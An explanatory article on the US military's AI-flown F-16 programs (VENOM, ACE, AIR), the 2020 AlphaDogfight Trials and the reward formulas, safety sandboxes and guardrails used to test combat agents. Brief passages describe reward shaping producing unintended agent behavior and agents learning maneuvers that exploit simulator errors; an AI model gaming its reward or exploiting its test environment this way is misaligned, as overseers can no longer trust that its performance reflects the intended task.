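# The AI-flown F-16s of the VENOM program: the July 2026 flights, what led to them and what followed

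## What DARPA and the Air Force announced in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 fighter jet in flight at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A test pilot was in the cockpit throughout. The jet belongs to the Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model (VENOM), a joint program of the Air Force and DARPA ("Viper" is pilots' nickname for the F-16). VENOM converts six ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for software that can fly and, in simulation, fight.

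In this field, an AI agent is software that reads the aircraft's state (such as its speed, height and attitude) and data from its sensors, then issues flight or tactical commands. An ordinary autopilot does something similar to hold a course that somebody has set, but a combat agent has to outmaneuver an opponent who is also making choices. Developers usually train combat agents by machine learning because nobody can write a rule in advance for every position that two fighters may get into.

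DARPA (2026) titled its announcement "DARPA, U.S. Air Force fly AI-controlled F-16". "AI-controlled" may slightly overstate the AI's role. Jennifer Svan reports in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the human pilot handled the takeoff, then monitored the cockpit while the AI operated the jet for most of the flight, and could take over at any time. A photo caption in the same article more carefully describes the aircraft as a "partially artificial intelligence-controlled jet".

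The modified jets began flying in June so that the team could check that they still worked safely with the new equipment, and flights under an agent's control followed in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. The 40th Flight Test Squadron at Eglin did most of this early work. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force gave the number of July flights or described the maneuvers, so the announcement is evidence that an agent can control this aircraft, but not yet of how well an agent would fight in it.

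Agents from an earlier DARPA program had already flown the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind research jet built from a two-seat F-16. Fortune (2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in that aircraft in May 2024. The July 2026 announcement was new because the aircraft was a standard F-16 of the kind the fleet already flies. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who was managing the work at DARPA, stressed that the team had automated the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, and he expected this to speed up the development of combat AI. He was judging his own program, but his expectation is plausible, since a method that works on a standard jet is at least a candidate for use on others, which could not be said of a method shown only on the X-62A.

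### Why software can fly an F-16

The F-16 is a compact single-engine fighter that attacks other aircraft and ground targets. The U.S. Air Force's undated fact sheet *F-16 Fighting Falcon* gives its top speed as 1,500 miles an hour, about twice the speed of sound at altitude, and counts 1,017 of the single-seat C and two-seat D models in the inventory. VENOM uses six F-16Cs, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026). The X-62A has room for two aviators, but in a single-seat VENOM jet one person has to judge how well the agent is flying and be ready to take back control at any moment.

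Software can fly such a jet because the jet has a fly-by-wire control system. In older aircraft, rods, cables and pulleys connect the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. Fly-by-wire replaces these with electronics. When an F-16 pilot presses on a small stick at the side of the cockpit, the pressure becomes an electrical signal. A flight control computer calculates how far each surface must move to produce the pitch or roll the pilot wants, and devices called actuators move the surfaces. NASA, which first flew a digital system of this kind in 1972, points out that such computers also make dozens of small adjustments a second without pilot input. Designers can therefore build aircraft that would otherwise be aerodynamically unstable, and the F-16 was an early example.

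The pilot of a fly-by-wire jet is thus already sending requests to a computer, and a second computer can send them too, without a robot arm to move the stick. The flight control computer still moves the control surfaces, so the agent doesn't have to keep the aircraft steady from moment to moment. The VENOM Autonomy Kit connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems, and the pilot uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA describes the link only as a "novel interface". King explained in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* in April 2025 that engineers were also adding an auto-throttle so that the agent could control thrust as well as the control surfaces.

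An agent flying the jet could also command a dangerous maneuver. Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the limits of speed, altitude, angle and load within which it can fly safely. Load is measured in multiples of gravity, or g, so in a 9 g turn an 80-kilogram pilot presses into the seat as if weighing 720 kilograms. According to the U.S. Air Force, the F-16 can withstand 9 g with full internal fuel tanks. The VENOM engineers planned to run tests in an F-16 simulator before any flight to make sure the jet would stay inside its envelope whatever the agent commanded.

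The pilot on board makes these tests safer but also limits how the agent can fly. King reports that the engineers had to confirm that the agent's commands could not damage the aircraft or injure the pilot, and that they would study how to manage aggressive maneuvers within what a person can physically withstand. With an uncrewed jet, engineers would need to protect only the aircraft, so an agent might fly it in ways that no one can test with a person on board.

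### On the loop and in the loop

Both announcements leave the pilot in a supervising role, which DARPA calls "human-on-the-loop". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it has a narrower sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out how the Pentagon's directive on such weapons divides them by what the human operator does:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
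- With a human on the loop, operators can monitor the weapon and halt its engagement of a target.
- With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

VENOM's testers apply the phrase to flying, where the pilot watches the agent and can stop it but does not approve each action. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon commanded the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron, the other squadron that tests these jets, when the first of them reached Eglin in 2024. The Aviationist quotes him as saying that the pilot keeps "the ability to start and stop specific algorithms" in real time and that a VENOM aircraft will never fly by itself without a human component. If the human were in the loop for flying, the software would have to wait for the pilot to approve every turn, which would make it of little use in a dogfight, where positions change by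 the second.

A pilot's ability to switch off an agent's flying does not determine who would decide to fire a missile in a war. The VENOM tests hardly raise that question, because the weapons are mostly simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Waller, then commander of the 40th Flight Test Squadron, said in a 2023 interview for Popular Science's *With VENOM, the Air Force aims to test autonomy on combat F-16s* that the jets would generally carry "no missiles, no bullets". He said the person in the cockpit would act as a safety observer, bringing the aircraft home and making sure the agent does nothing unintended, and would also evaluate how well the system performs.

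### Within and beyond visual range

Air forces divide air combat into two kinds by distance. Within visual range, pilots can see each other and may end up in a dogfight, where each tries to turn into a position to shoot. Beyond visual range, a crew can track its opponents only with radar, other sensors, and data links that share what friendly aircraft have detected.

DARPA's research started with dogfighting partly as a way to build trust in the software. *ACE*, DARPA's program page for Air Combat Evolution, presents the dogfight as a challenge problem for that purpose. The program's designers wanted software to handle the details of maneuver while a human might work out the overall strategy, choose the targets and pick the weapons. Pilots will hand over that much only to software they trust, and the designers held that it should earn this trust in close combat before anyone moved on to longer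 distances. By September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* was describing mock dogfights by AI-enabled systems as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

That is a large step. A close fight is mainly a problem of geometry and energy, which means knowing where the other aircraft is, how fast it is going and which of the two can turn inside the other. At long range, the agent may not know where the opponent is or how many there are, and the opponent may be feeding the agent's sensors false information. DARPA's *AIR*, the page for the follow-on program Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, lists difficulties that earlier research had "previously avoided", including fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and models that have to predict events from uncertain knowledge of both sides. Valpiani said in the July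 announcement that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

Sensors are also a reason for using ordinary F-16s. Waller told Popular Science that VENOM would test things that the X-62A could not, because the agents would work with real combat systems instead of the simulated ones they had used before. He mentioned radar and electronic warfare, which involves jamming and deceiving an enemy's sensors and protecting one's own. An agent for long-range combat depends on this equipment, much of which a dogfighting agent can do without.

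### How the four programs fit together

This history involves four programs that overlap in time. Air Combat Evolution (ACE) showed that an agent could fly a real jet in a dogfight. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) reported that the agency's agents had flown the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot, in tests that began in 2023 at Edwards Air Force Base, California. VENOM started under ACE, whose contractors designed the Autonomy Kit. Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) now uses the VENOM jets to develop agents for combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Through the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters.

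| Program | Owner | Aircraft | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | DARPA | X-62A VISTA, a single research jet | Build trust in AI through dogfights within visual range |
| VENOM | Air Force and DARPA | Six converted F-16s at Eglin | Provide test aircraft on which AI agents can fly with real combat systems |
| AIR | DARPA | The VENOM F-16s, then an uncrewed combat aircraft | Develop AI for multi-aircraft combat beyond visual range |
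| CCA | Air Force | FQ-42 (General Atomics) and FQ-44 (Anduril), both uncrewed | Add numbers, reach and awareness to crewed fighter formations |

The last two rows of the table are less closely connected than they appear. DARPA expects the capabilities developed under AIR to serve many future operations, including CCA, but the Air Force is already buying its CCA software by another route, so an agent that does well in a VENOM jet isn't guaranteed a place in those aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that six companies hold contracts to supply what the service calls mission autonomy, and that the service plans to choose a primary provider for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027. It wants more than 150 combat-capable CCA by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

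The tests can still help by producing data and experience from real flights. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*, published in August 2026, reports a plan to move from single-aircraft flights to tests with several aircraft over the following 12 to 24 months, and lists CCA among the programs that could use the results. If the plan holds, some results will come after the Air Force has picked its first primary software provider, so they would matter more for later versions of the software than for that choice.

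The VENOM jets belong to the test force at Eglin, not to a combat squadron. Developmental testers there check whether the equipment works and is safe, and operational testers check whether it would be useful to the crews who have to fight with it. The Aviationist reports that the VENOM aircraft will always have a pilot aboard, whereas the Air Force's QF-16 target drones are F-16s that can fly without one. The program's eventual aim is not a self-flying F-16 for combat. In 2023, when the program was still being planned, Popular Science described its purpose as developing software that could one day fly a drone alongside piloted aircraft.

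## 2019–2020: how AI agents learned to dogfight in simulation

DARPA announced ACE in May 2019 and chose to start with dogfights, although it predicted in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) that they "should be rare in the future". Fighter pilots learn combat maneuvers as soon as they can take off, navigate and land, and they refine their performance and earn trust in dogfights. DARPA wanted its agents to train the same way. A dogfight also suits machine learning, because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and physics limits what each aircraft can do. Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office running ACE, called it "a closed-world problem" in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the agency's first contest. He thought machines were still a long way from making the intuitive decisions involved in managing a whole battle.

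Some pilots value the dogfight for a similar reason. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander reported in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* never having met a pilot who was above average at dogfighting but struggled in other missions. This may not hold for software, because an agent trained only to dogfight need not have the general abilities that probably help good human dogfighters in other missions.

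### The geometry and energy of a turn

In a level turn, an aircraft banks, which tilts the lift of its wings to one side. Part of the lift still holds up the weight, and the rest pulls the aircraft around the circle. The load factor n is the lift divided by the weight W, and it is also the number of g that the pilot feels. The sideways part of the lift is W√(n² − 1). To keep the aircraft moving at speed v around a circle of radius r, this must equal Wv²/(gr), where g is the acceleration of gravity. Murman (2003), in *Introduction to Aircraft Performance and Static Stability*, a lecture at MIT, equates the two, and the weight cancels:

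r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))

turn rate = v / r = g√(n² − 1) / v

A jet flying at 246 meters a second (550 miles an hour) in a 5 g turn has a turn radius of 246² / (9.81 × √(5² − 1)), or about 1,260 meters, where 9.81 m/s² is the acceleration due to gravity. It turns at 0.195 radians (about 11 degrees) a second and completes a full circle in 32 seconds. At 9 g and the same speed, the radius is about 690 meters and the turn rate is about 20 degrees a second. After ten seconds, the 9 g jet has turned 204 degrees and the 5 g jet 112 degrees.

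The Aviationist's *Here Are The Basic Fighter Maneuvers Fundamentals You Need To Understand Dogfights* (2020) describes two basic fights, and the tighter turn helps in both. In a one-circle fight, the jets turn nose to nose, and the smaller radius matters most. In a two-circle fight, they chase each other nose to tail, and the jet with the higher turn rate gains on the other.

A 9 g turn also uses up energy much faster. The drag from producing lift grows with the square of the load factor, so at a given speed and height it is 3.2 times as large at 9 g as at 5 g. If total drag exceeds the engine's thrust, the jet has to lose speed or height. Engineers combine height and speed into "energy height", h + v²/2g, in which 246 meters a second is equivalent to about 3,080 meters of altitude. Flying more slowly also tightens the turn, but a slow wing can't produce enough lift for 9 g. The best turn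 comes at the "corner velocity", the lowest speed at which the aircraft can reach its maximum load. The aircraft may not have enough thrust to sustain that turn, as in an example in *Turning Flight*, a set of Virginia Tech course notes. A dogfighter therefore has to keep judging whether a better angle now is worth being slower or lower a few seconds later.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA tested whether software could learn to make such judgments in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held ahead of the main ACE program. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the arena and ran the events. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), a paper by four APL staff, describes them. DARPA selected eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.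 They included a four-person firm and Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16.

The arena simulated the F-16 using JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft moves in response to its controls. It ran faster than real time, so an agent could fight far more often than any pilot. APL supplied practice opponents of rising difficulty. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. A scripted opponent might brake hard to make a pursuer overshoot. The best opponent had learned by self-play, fighting earlier copies of itself.

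At the first trial, in November 2019, many agents could hardly fly the aircraft. By the second, in January 2020, the agents' flying looked to pilots "a lot like basic fighter maneuvers", according to Colonel Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's manager of ACE, quoted in Aviation Week. The pandemic then extended the program. The agents fought each other in an online scrimmage in May, and APL broadcast the final from its laboratory on 18–20 August.

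No agent fired bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone reaching one degree to each side of its nose. The rate of damage depended on the distance d in feet:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

An opponent 2,500 feet away lost 0.2 units of health a second, and one 1,000 feet away lost 0.8. An aircraft lost the fight if its health reached zero or if it sank below an altitude of 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

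On the first day of the final, the agents fought APL's opponents, and on the second they fought each other. The best four went into a knockout, with 20 fights in each match. Lockheed Martin's agent beat PhysicsAI's 13–2 and Heron's beat Aurora's 17–2. Heron, a small company, then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 to win the championship.

Heron's agent, Falco, next met a human pilot. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot, call sign "Banger", who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for F-16 weapons instructors. He wore a virtual-reality headset and flew with replica controls. The two simulated jets started each of five fights on equal terms, with guns only, and Falco won all five. It won the early ones quickly, around the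 merge, when the opponents first pass each other. In the last, Banger took the fight down to the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic, since Heron's agents had flown into the deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but Heron had since trained Falco to avoid this. The Navy commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco over the five fights and none by Banger.

### Inside Lockheed Martin's agent

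Pope, Ide and colleagues trained the runner-up, an agent they named PHANG-MAN, by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023) describes their method in detail.

Researchers usually set up such a problem as a Markov decision process. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) defines one by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that sets the weight given to later rewards. The goal of training is to find a policy π, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗrₜ].

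The agent received its own altitude, attitude, velocity, acceleration, fuel, thrust and control positions. It also received the opponent's altitude, attitude and velocity, the distance and direction to the opponent, and the change in many of these values over the previous fifth of a second. The simulator supplied every value without sensor noise.

The agent set four controls fifty times per simulated second: aileron for roll, elevator for pitch, rudder for yaw, and throttle. Each could take any value in a continuous range. The agent had no ready-made maneuvers to choose from, so it had to learn to fly and fight at the same time.

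**Rewards.** The simulator rewarded agents only for doing damage, which an untrained agent might never do. The team therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps toward that goal, a technique called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues point out that rewarding these steps settles part of the solution in advance and may encourage behavior that nobody intended.

Most of the rewards depend on two angles. The track angle θ lies between the agent's nose and the opponent, so it is zero when the agent points at the opponent. The adverse angle φ lies between the opponent's tail and the agent, so it is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when it is directly in front. The formulas below divide both angles by 180 so that they run from 0 to 1. The formulas also use a smooth switch, S(x, k, m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), which rises from 0 to 1 as x passes m, more abruptly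 when k is large.

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | −θ^λ | Penalty for pointing away from the opponent |
| Position | (θ − 2) · S(φ, 18, ½) − θ + 1 | About 1 − θ behind the opponent, about −1 in front |
| Own gun | w(d) · [1 − S(θ, 100,000, 1/180)] | Reward for holding the opponent within one degree of the nose |
| Opponent's gun | −u(d) · S(φ, 800, 178/180) | Penalty for being within two degrees of the opponent's nose |
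| Hard deck | −4 · [1 − S(h, 1/20, 1,300)] | Penalty that grows as height h falls past 1,300 feet |

The weight w(d) makes the gun reward depend on distance. It equals b · S(d, 1/50, 1,000) below 1,950 feet and b · [1 − S(d, 1/50, 2,900)] above, where b sets the size of the reward. The reward switches on at about 1,000 feet and off at about 2,900. u(d) has the same form, but its limits are about 400 and 4,100 feet. As a result, the agent learned to stay out of the opponent's line of fire even when it was much too far away to be hit.

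**Specialized policies.** The team combined these terms in different ways to train three separate low-level policies, each able to fight a whole battle alone:

- The *control zone* policy tries to settle behind the opponent, in the region where pilots say that nothing the opponent does can undo the advantage. Its reward is the sum of the position, gun and hard-deck terms, with b = 3, plus a reward for closing in from behind and a penalty for coming so close that it might overshoot.
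- The *aggressive shooter* has an aim term, −θ^(4/9), in place of the position term. For its own gun, b rises from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet, so it learns to take close and damaging shots.
- The *conservative shooter* uses the same sum with b = 3 at every distance. It holds on to any firing position it gets, even a distant one, and evades more readily.

The position term explains much of the difference between the control zone policy and the shooters. In front of the opponent, it is about −1 whichever way the agent points, which discourages the control zone policy from attacking head-on. The shooters' rewards have no such term, and they learned to attack from every side. The exponent of 4/9 in their track angle penalty also sharpens their aim. Improving the track angle from ten degrees to one raises a shooter's reward by about 0.18, compared with 0.05 if the penalty were proportional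 to the angle.

**Learning.** All three policies learned through an algorithm called soft actor-critic. It trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of how good each action is (the critic), and it looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ E[rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ))]

where H is the entropy of the policy, E[−log π(a|s)], a measure of how varied its choices are, and α sets how much variety is worth. The entropy term keeps the agent trying new maneuvers when it has not yet found a good one. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) moves toward a target made of the reward just received and the discounted value of what follows:

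r + γE[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Training minimizes half the squared difference between the estimate and the target. It then adjusts the actor to minimize E[α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a)], which makes highly valued actions more likely without making the policy too deterministic.

A higher-level policy, the policy selector, chose among the three specialists ten times a second. The team froze the specialists before training the selector, so that they would not change while it learned. The selector's reward was close to the contest's scoring: the two gun terms with b = 5, the hard-deck penalty, and a small aim penalty, −θ. Both levels used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision. The specialists made fifty decisions a second, so a reward two seconds away counted for about 37 percent of an immediate one. The selector made ten, so a reward was discounted that much only if it was ten seconds away. The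 selector could therefore give weight to an advantage that would help only later in the fight.

Each specialist took up to a month to train and the selector up to a week, with 21 simulators running in parallel on a rented machine. The agent started against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than half of its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier versions of the agent and imitations of rival teams' agents, and arranged more fights against the difficult ones. In all, the agent fought thirty opponents besides itself.

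Before the final, the team tested 13 versions of its agent, each in 100 fights against each of three opponents. The version it entered won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57, while the earliest, which had only two specialists, won 157 and lost 105. Against every opponent, the selector did at least as well as the best single specialist, and often much better. The opponents were the team's own, so the scores are better evidence of progress than of strength against unfamiliar opponents.

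### How Heron's agent beat it

To train Falco, Heron relied on a varied league of 102 agents, which differed in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco fought them over about five weeks, and Heron counted at least 4 billion training examples. Heron's lead developer, Ben Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco changed its controls only about ten times a second, while many rivals changed theirs fifty times. He credited the smoother flying with keeping opponents inside the one-degree cone.

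Most fights in the final ended in the first nose-to-nose exchange. Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7 percent more hits than Falco, but from farther away, where each hit did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to break off and position itself for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that two of their own training choices led it to break off. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health to make practice fights last longer, and they had not given the agent data on its opponent's remaining health, so it could turn away from an opponent that was nearly defeated.

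Their reward formulas suggest another cause. At 800 feet the weight on the agent's own hits, S(800, 1/50, 1,000), is only about 0.02, while the penalty for being hit is still almost at full strength. The agent therefore had almost nothing to gain from shooting at the range where the contest's scoring rewarded hits most. Reward shaping risks side effects like this one, which hurt Lockheed Martin most in the exchanges that decided the match.

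### What the 5–0 result showed

Luck is a poor explanation for Falco's 5–0 win, although an agent that wins only 55 percent of such fights in the long run would sweep five about once in twenty attempts. The count of gun attacks was 15 to none, and Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. That agent had just lost 16–4 to Falco, so the pilots' defeats probably came largely from advantages that both agents had.

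One was perfect information, meaning that each agent had the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude at every instant. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* points out that an agent in a real aircraft could not have this, because no jet has flawless vision in every direction. A pilot in a headset has to find the other jet, keep it in sight and estimate where it is heading. Banger's display did include a pointer toward an opponent who was out of view, but reading a pointer is slower and less exact than receiving the numbers. The contest therefore tested how well an agent could maneuver and aim when it knew exactly where its opponent was, but did not test how it would fare with a late or wrong estimate.

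The other advantage was the head-on gun attack, which air forces forbid in training. Pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or fire from an angle too close to head-on, because aircraft that point at each other may collide. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision and that a pilot who destroys an opponent at such close range may fly into the wreckage. Banger said that years under these rules had shaped his habits and that the agent exploited those habits. Falco's tactic was not cheating, since the rules would not apply in a war, but Banger had never been allowed to practice against it. A squadron that expected the attack could train a defense. Banger lasted longer as the match went on, while Falco was not allowed to learn between fights.

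The simulated gun made the tactic look better than it is. The Navy commander explains that a pilot with a real gun has to judge the range, the plane of the target's motion and how far ahead of it to aim, and has only about three seconds to do so at a head-on merge. In the contest, the agent only had to keep its nose on the target. The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) objects that it didn't even have to pull a trigger. Bell admitted that Heron would have had very little data to teach the agent when to fire.

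The simulation also helped Banger in some ways. He sat in a chair and felt none of the 9 g that he pulled in the last fight. In a real jet, he would have had to strain every muscle to stay conscious, which would have made the fight harder for him but not for an agent. On the other hand, he lacked the physical sensations that help a pilot judge what the aircraft is doing, and GTRI (2020), whose own agent came sixth, notes that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

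The lack of danger to life may have influenced the agents more than the pilot. Falco finished most of its wins over Lockheed Martin's agent with only a little health left. The contest scored these as full victories, but in the air both jets would have taken heavy damage, and no commander would routinely accept that with a person aboard. A commander might accept it for an uncrewed aircraft, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous system take that shot for him. Pope and colleagues argue that their more cautious agent would make the better wingman where survival matters. They have an interest in saying so, but the scoring supports them.

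The trials showed that software could learn to fly and fight a simulated F-16 at an expert's level in less than a year. Pope and colleagues cite an earlier agent, built on a different method, that had already defeated a weapons school graduate in an Air Force simulation. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". He estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat jet such as the F-16.

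Lockheed Martin's team had already seen, on a small scale, how an agent can fail outside its training environment. When the team ran the same agent on a different type of graphics processor, the outputs differed by about one part in a million, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. At fifty decisions a second the differences added up, and the agent lost some fights it should have won. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals. A real aircraft would differ from the simulator far more, and the team planned to train later agents with imperfect information and other aircraft models before trying them in flight. DARPA's own program moved on to real aircraft, and by February 2023 the agency had reported that ACE agents had flown the X-62A (DARPA, 2023).

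## 2021–2023: the first AI dogfights in a real jet

ACE originally planned to have its agents fly smaller aircraft after the simulator and before a fighter, but the program skipped that step. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, estimated that this saved a year or more. The program could go straight to a full-size jet because the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards already had one that could fly safely under unproven software.

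### An F-16 that imitates other aircraft

That jet was the X-62A, or VISTA (Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft). Its builders took it from the F-16 production line to modify it, and it first flew in April 1992, according to *VISTA*, a briefing on the aircraft (Thurling and Landers, 2001). It was designed to handle like other aircraft, so that pilots could feel how a new design behaved before flying it. In 1996, it imitated the F-22 fighter, with simulated engine and hydraulic failures, and India's Light Combat Aircraft. In 1998, it imitated the X-38, an uncrewed prototype of a lifeboat for astronauts. It moved to the Test Pilot School in 2000, where students used it to experience how both well-behaved and dangerous aircraft handle.

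To imitate another aircraft, the computer works out how that aircraft would respond to the pilot's controls. It then looks for the surface movements that will make the X-62A respond in the same way. Near any one speed and height, engineers can approximate the X-62A's own motion by

ẋ = Ax + Bu

Here x lists quantities such as pitch rate and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), ẋ is how fast they are changing, and u lists the positions of the control surfaces. A describes how the aircraft moves if the surfaces stay still, and B how strongly each surface affects it. If the motion of the imitated aircraft would be changing at the rate ẋₘ, the surfaces should go to

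u = B⁺(ẋₘ − Ax)

where B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B, which serves as a way of dividing by B when no exact division exists. Thurling and Landers use such an inverse in a worked example, in which the X-62A imitates a NASA remotely piloted aircraft that weighed only about 3,200 pounds. The quality of the match depends on how accurate A and B are, and on the actuators, which take time to move.

By 2021, the equipment was outdated. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), Chris Cotting, the school's director of research, compared the old computers to the colorful iMacs of around 2000. The Air Force Research Laboratory invested $15 million in an upgrade, and the Air Force changed the jet's designation from NF-16D to X-62A on 14 June 2021 (Casem, *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A*, 2021). The work lasted until the summer of 2022. The contractor Calspan built a new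 simulation system, and Lockheed Martin supplied its algorithm, which makes the jet follow a model. Lockheed Martin also built the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), a computer architecture that can host agents from different developers.

The pilot in command sits in the back, with all the primary controls. When Breaking Defense visited in late 2022, only three people were qualified for that seat. The front seat requires no flying qualification, only a flight physical, and usually an engineer sits there to run the simulation or watch over the agent. (Frank Kendall also sat there in 2024, according to Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*.)

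### From an agent's command to the control surfaces

In a typical test, the pilot first brings the jet to the right height and speed, and the person in front loads a simulated aircraft. The pilot engages the simulation, the person in front selects an agent on a tablet, and a button in the cockpit hands over control. A command then travels as follows:

1. SACS sends the agent data on the state of the aircraft and of its opponent.
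2. The agent answers with commands for stick, rudder and throttle, the controls that ACE gave its agents according to Search (2025), in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*.
3. The simulation system works out how the imitated aircraft would respond and what the X-62A must do to match it.
4. The F-16's flight control computer sends the resulting commands to the actuators, which move the surfaces.
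5. Sensors measure the new motion, and the cycle starts again.

The commands vary with the software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe a later test in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). Their program issued a load factor and a roll rate instead of stick positions. SACS converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of software set the elevator, aileron and rudder deflections.

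In either case, according to Calspan, the new software runs beside the original flight control computer rather than replacing it. Engineers set limits for each test, which they call a "safety sandbox". If the jet crosses one, the simulation system disengages automatically and the normal F-16 controls return. The pilot in the back can also disengage it at any moment. ACE's limits covered the flight envelope, collisions with the ground or other aircraft, and the use of simulated weapons.

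This arrangement let engineers work quickly with the jet. Aviation authorities have no established way to certify a machine-learning agent for a safety-critical system, because nobody can fully explain or check the agent's decisions, but the X-62A's safety did not depend on the agent. Thurling and Landers had similarly noted in 2001 that engineers could reprogram the simulation computers in under an hour, with little paperwork, because those computers were not critical to safe flight.

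But engaging the old simulation system reduced the jet's flight envelope, limiting it to 6.8 g, compared with 9 g for an ordinary F-16. At 246 meters a second, the turn-rate formula gives about 15 degrees a second at 6.8 g and 20 at 9 g, so an unrestricted opponent would gain roughly 50 degrees in ten seconds. An agent in the X-62A may therefore have had to fight at a disadvantage, though the new system may allow more than 6.8 g.

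A safety trip also ends the test, which is wasteful if the agent has only strayed slightly. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler method on the X-62A. Their software keeps predicting what would happen if the jet began an escape turn at once. The margin h is, roughly, the smallest distance to any limit along that predicted path. The command sent to the jet is a blend:

command = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × escape command, with λ = e^(−βh)

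where β sets how early the blending begins. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the request passes unchanged. At the limit, λ is 1 and the escape command takes over completely. If βh is 1, λ is 0.37, so a request for 4 g and an escape command of 2 g produce about 3.3 g.

The team flew 14 tests in five flights and counts all 14 as successes, even though the pilot tried to break the limits. For load, the software simply capped requests at 4 g, and the measured load still exceeded 4 g by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded late. A person made the requests in every test, so the team has yet to show that the method can restrain an agent that has learned to fly near the limits.

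### Why the simulator and the aircraft differ

The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials fought in the kind of simulation they had trained in. A real jet never quite matches its simulator, partly because engineers simplify the equations. The model behind the escape turn, for instance, treats the F-16 as a point, ignores wind and assumes that the jet always travels where its nose points. Those simplifications may be acceptable for keeping a jet inside a block of airspace, but not for aiming a gun. In a hard turn, a fighter's nose points several degrees away from its direction of travel, and the gun in the trials reached only one degree to each side. Reinforcement learning can make a simulator's errors more damaging, because an agent that practices for billions of steps is likely to find maneuvers that work only because of those errors.

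Delay is another difference. Singletary and colleagues describe the response of the load factor N to a command u by

dN/dt = (u − N) / τ

The time constant τ is the time the jet takes to complete about 63 percent of a commanded change. If τ were 0.3 seconds, a jet flying at 1 g and commanded to pull 6 g would reach only 4.2 g in that time. An agent that makes fifty decisions a second would have issued 15 commands by then, and if it had trained with a faster response, it might keep pulling and overshoot. Late information causes similar problems. A jet turning at 15 degrees a second moves its nose 1.5 degrees in a tenth of a second, enough to carry an opponent out of a one-degree cone.

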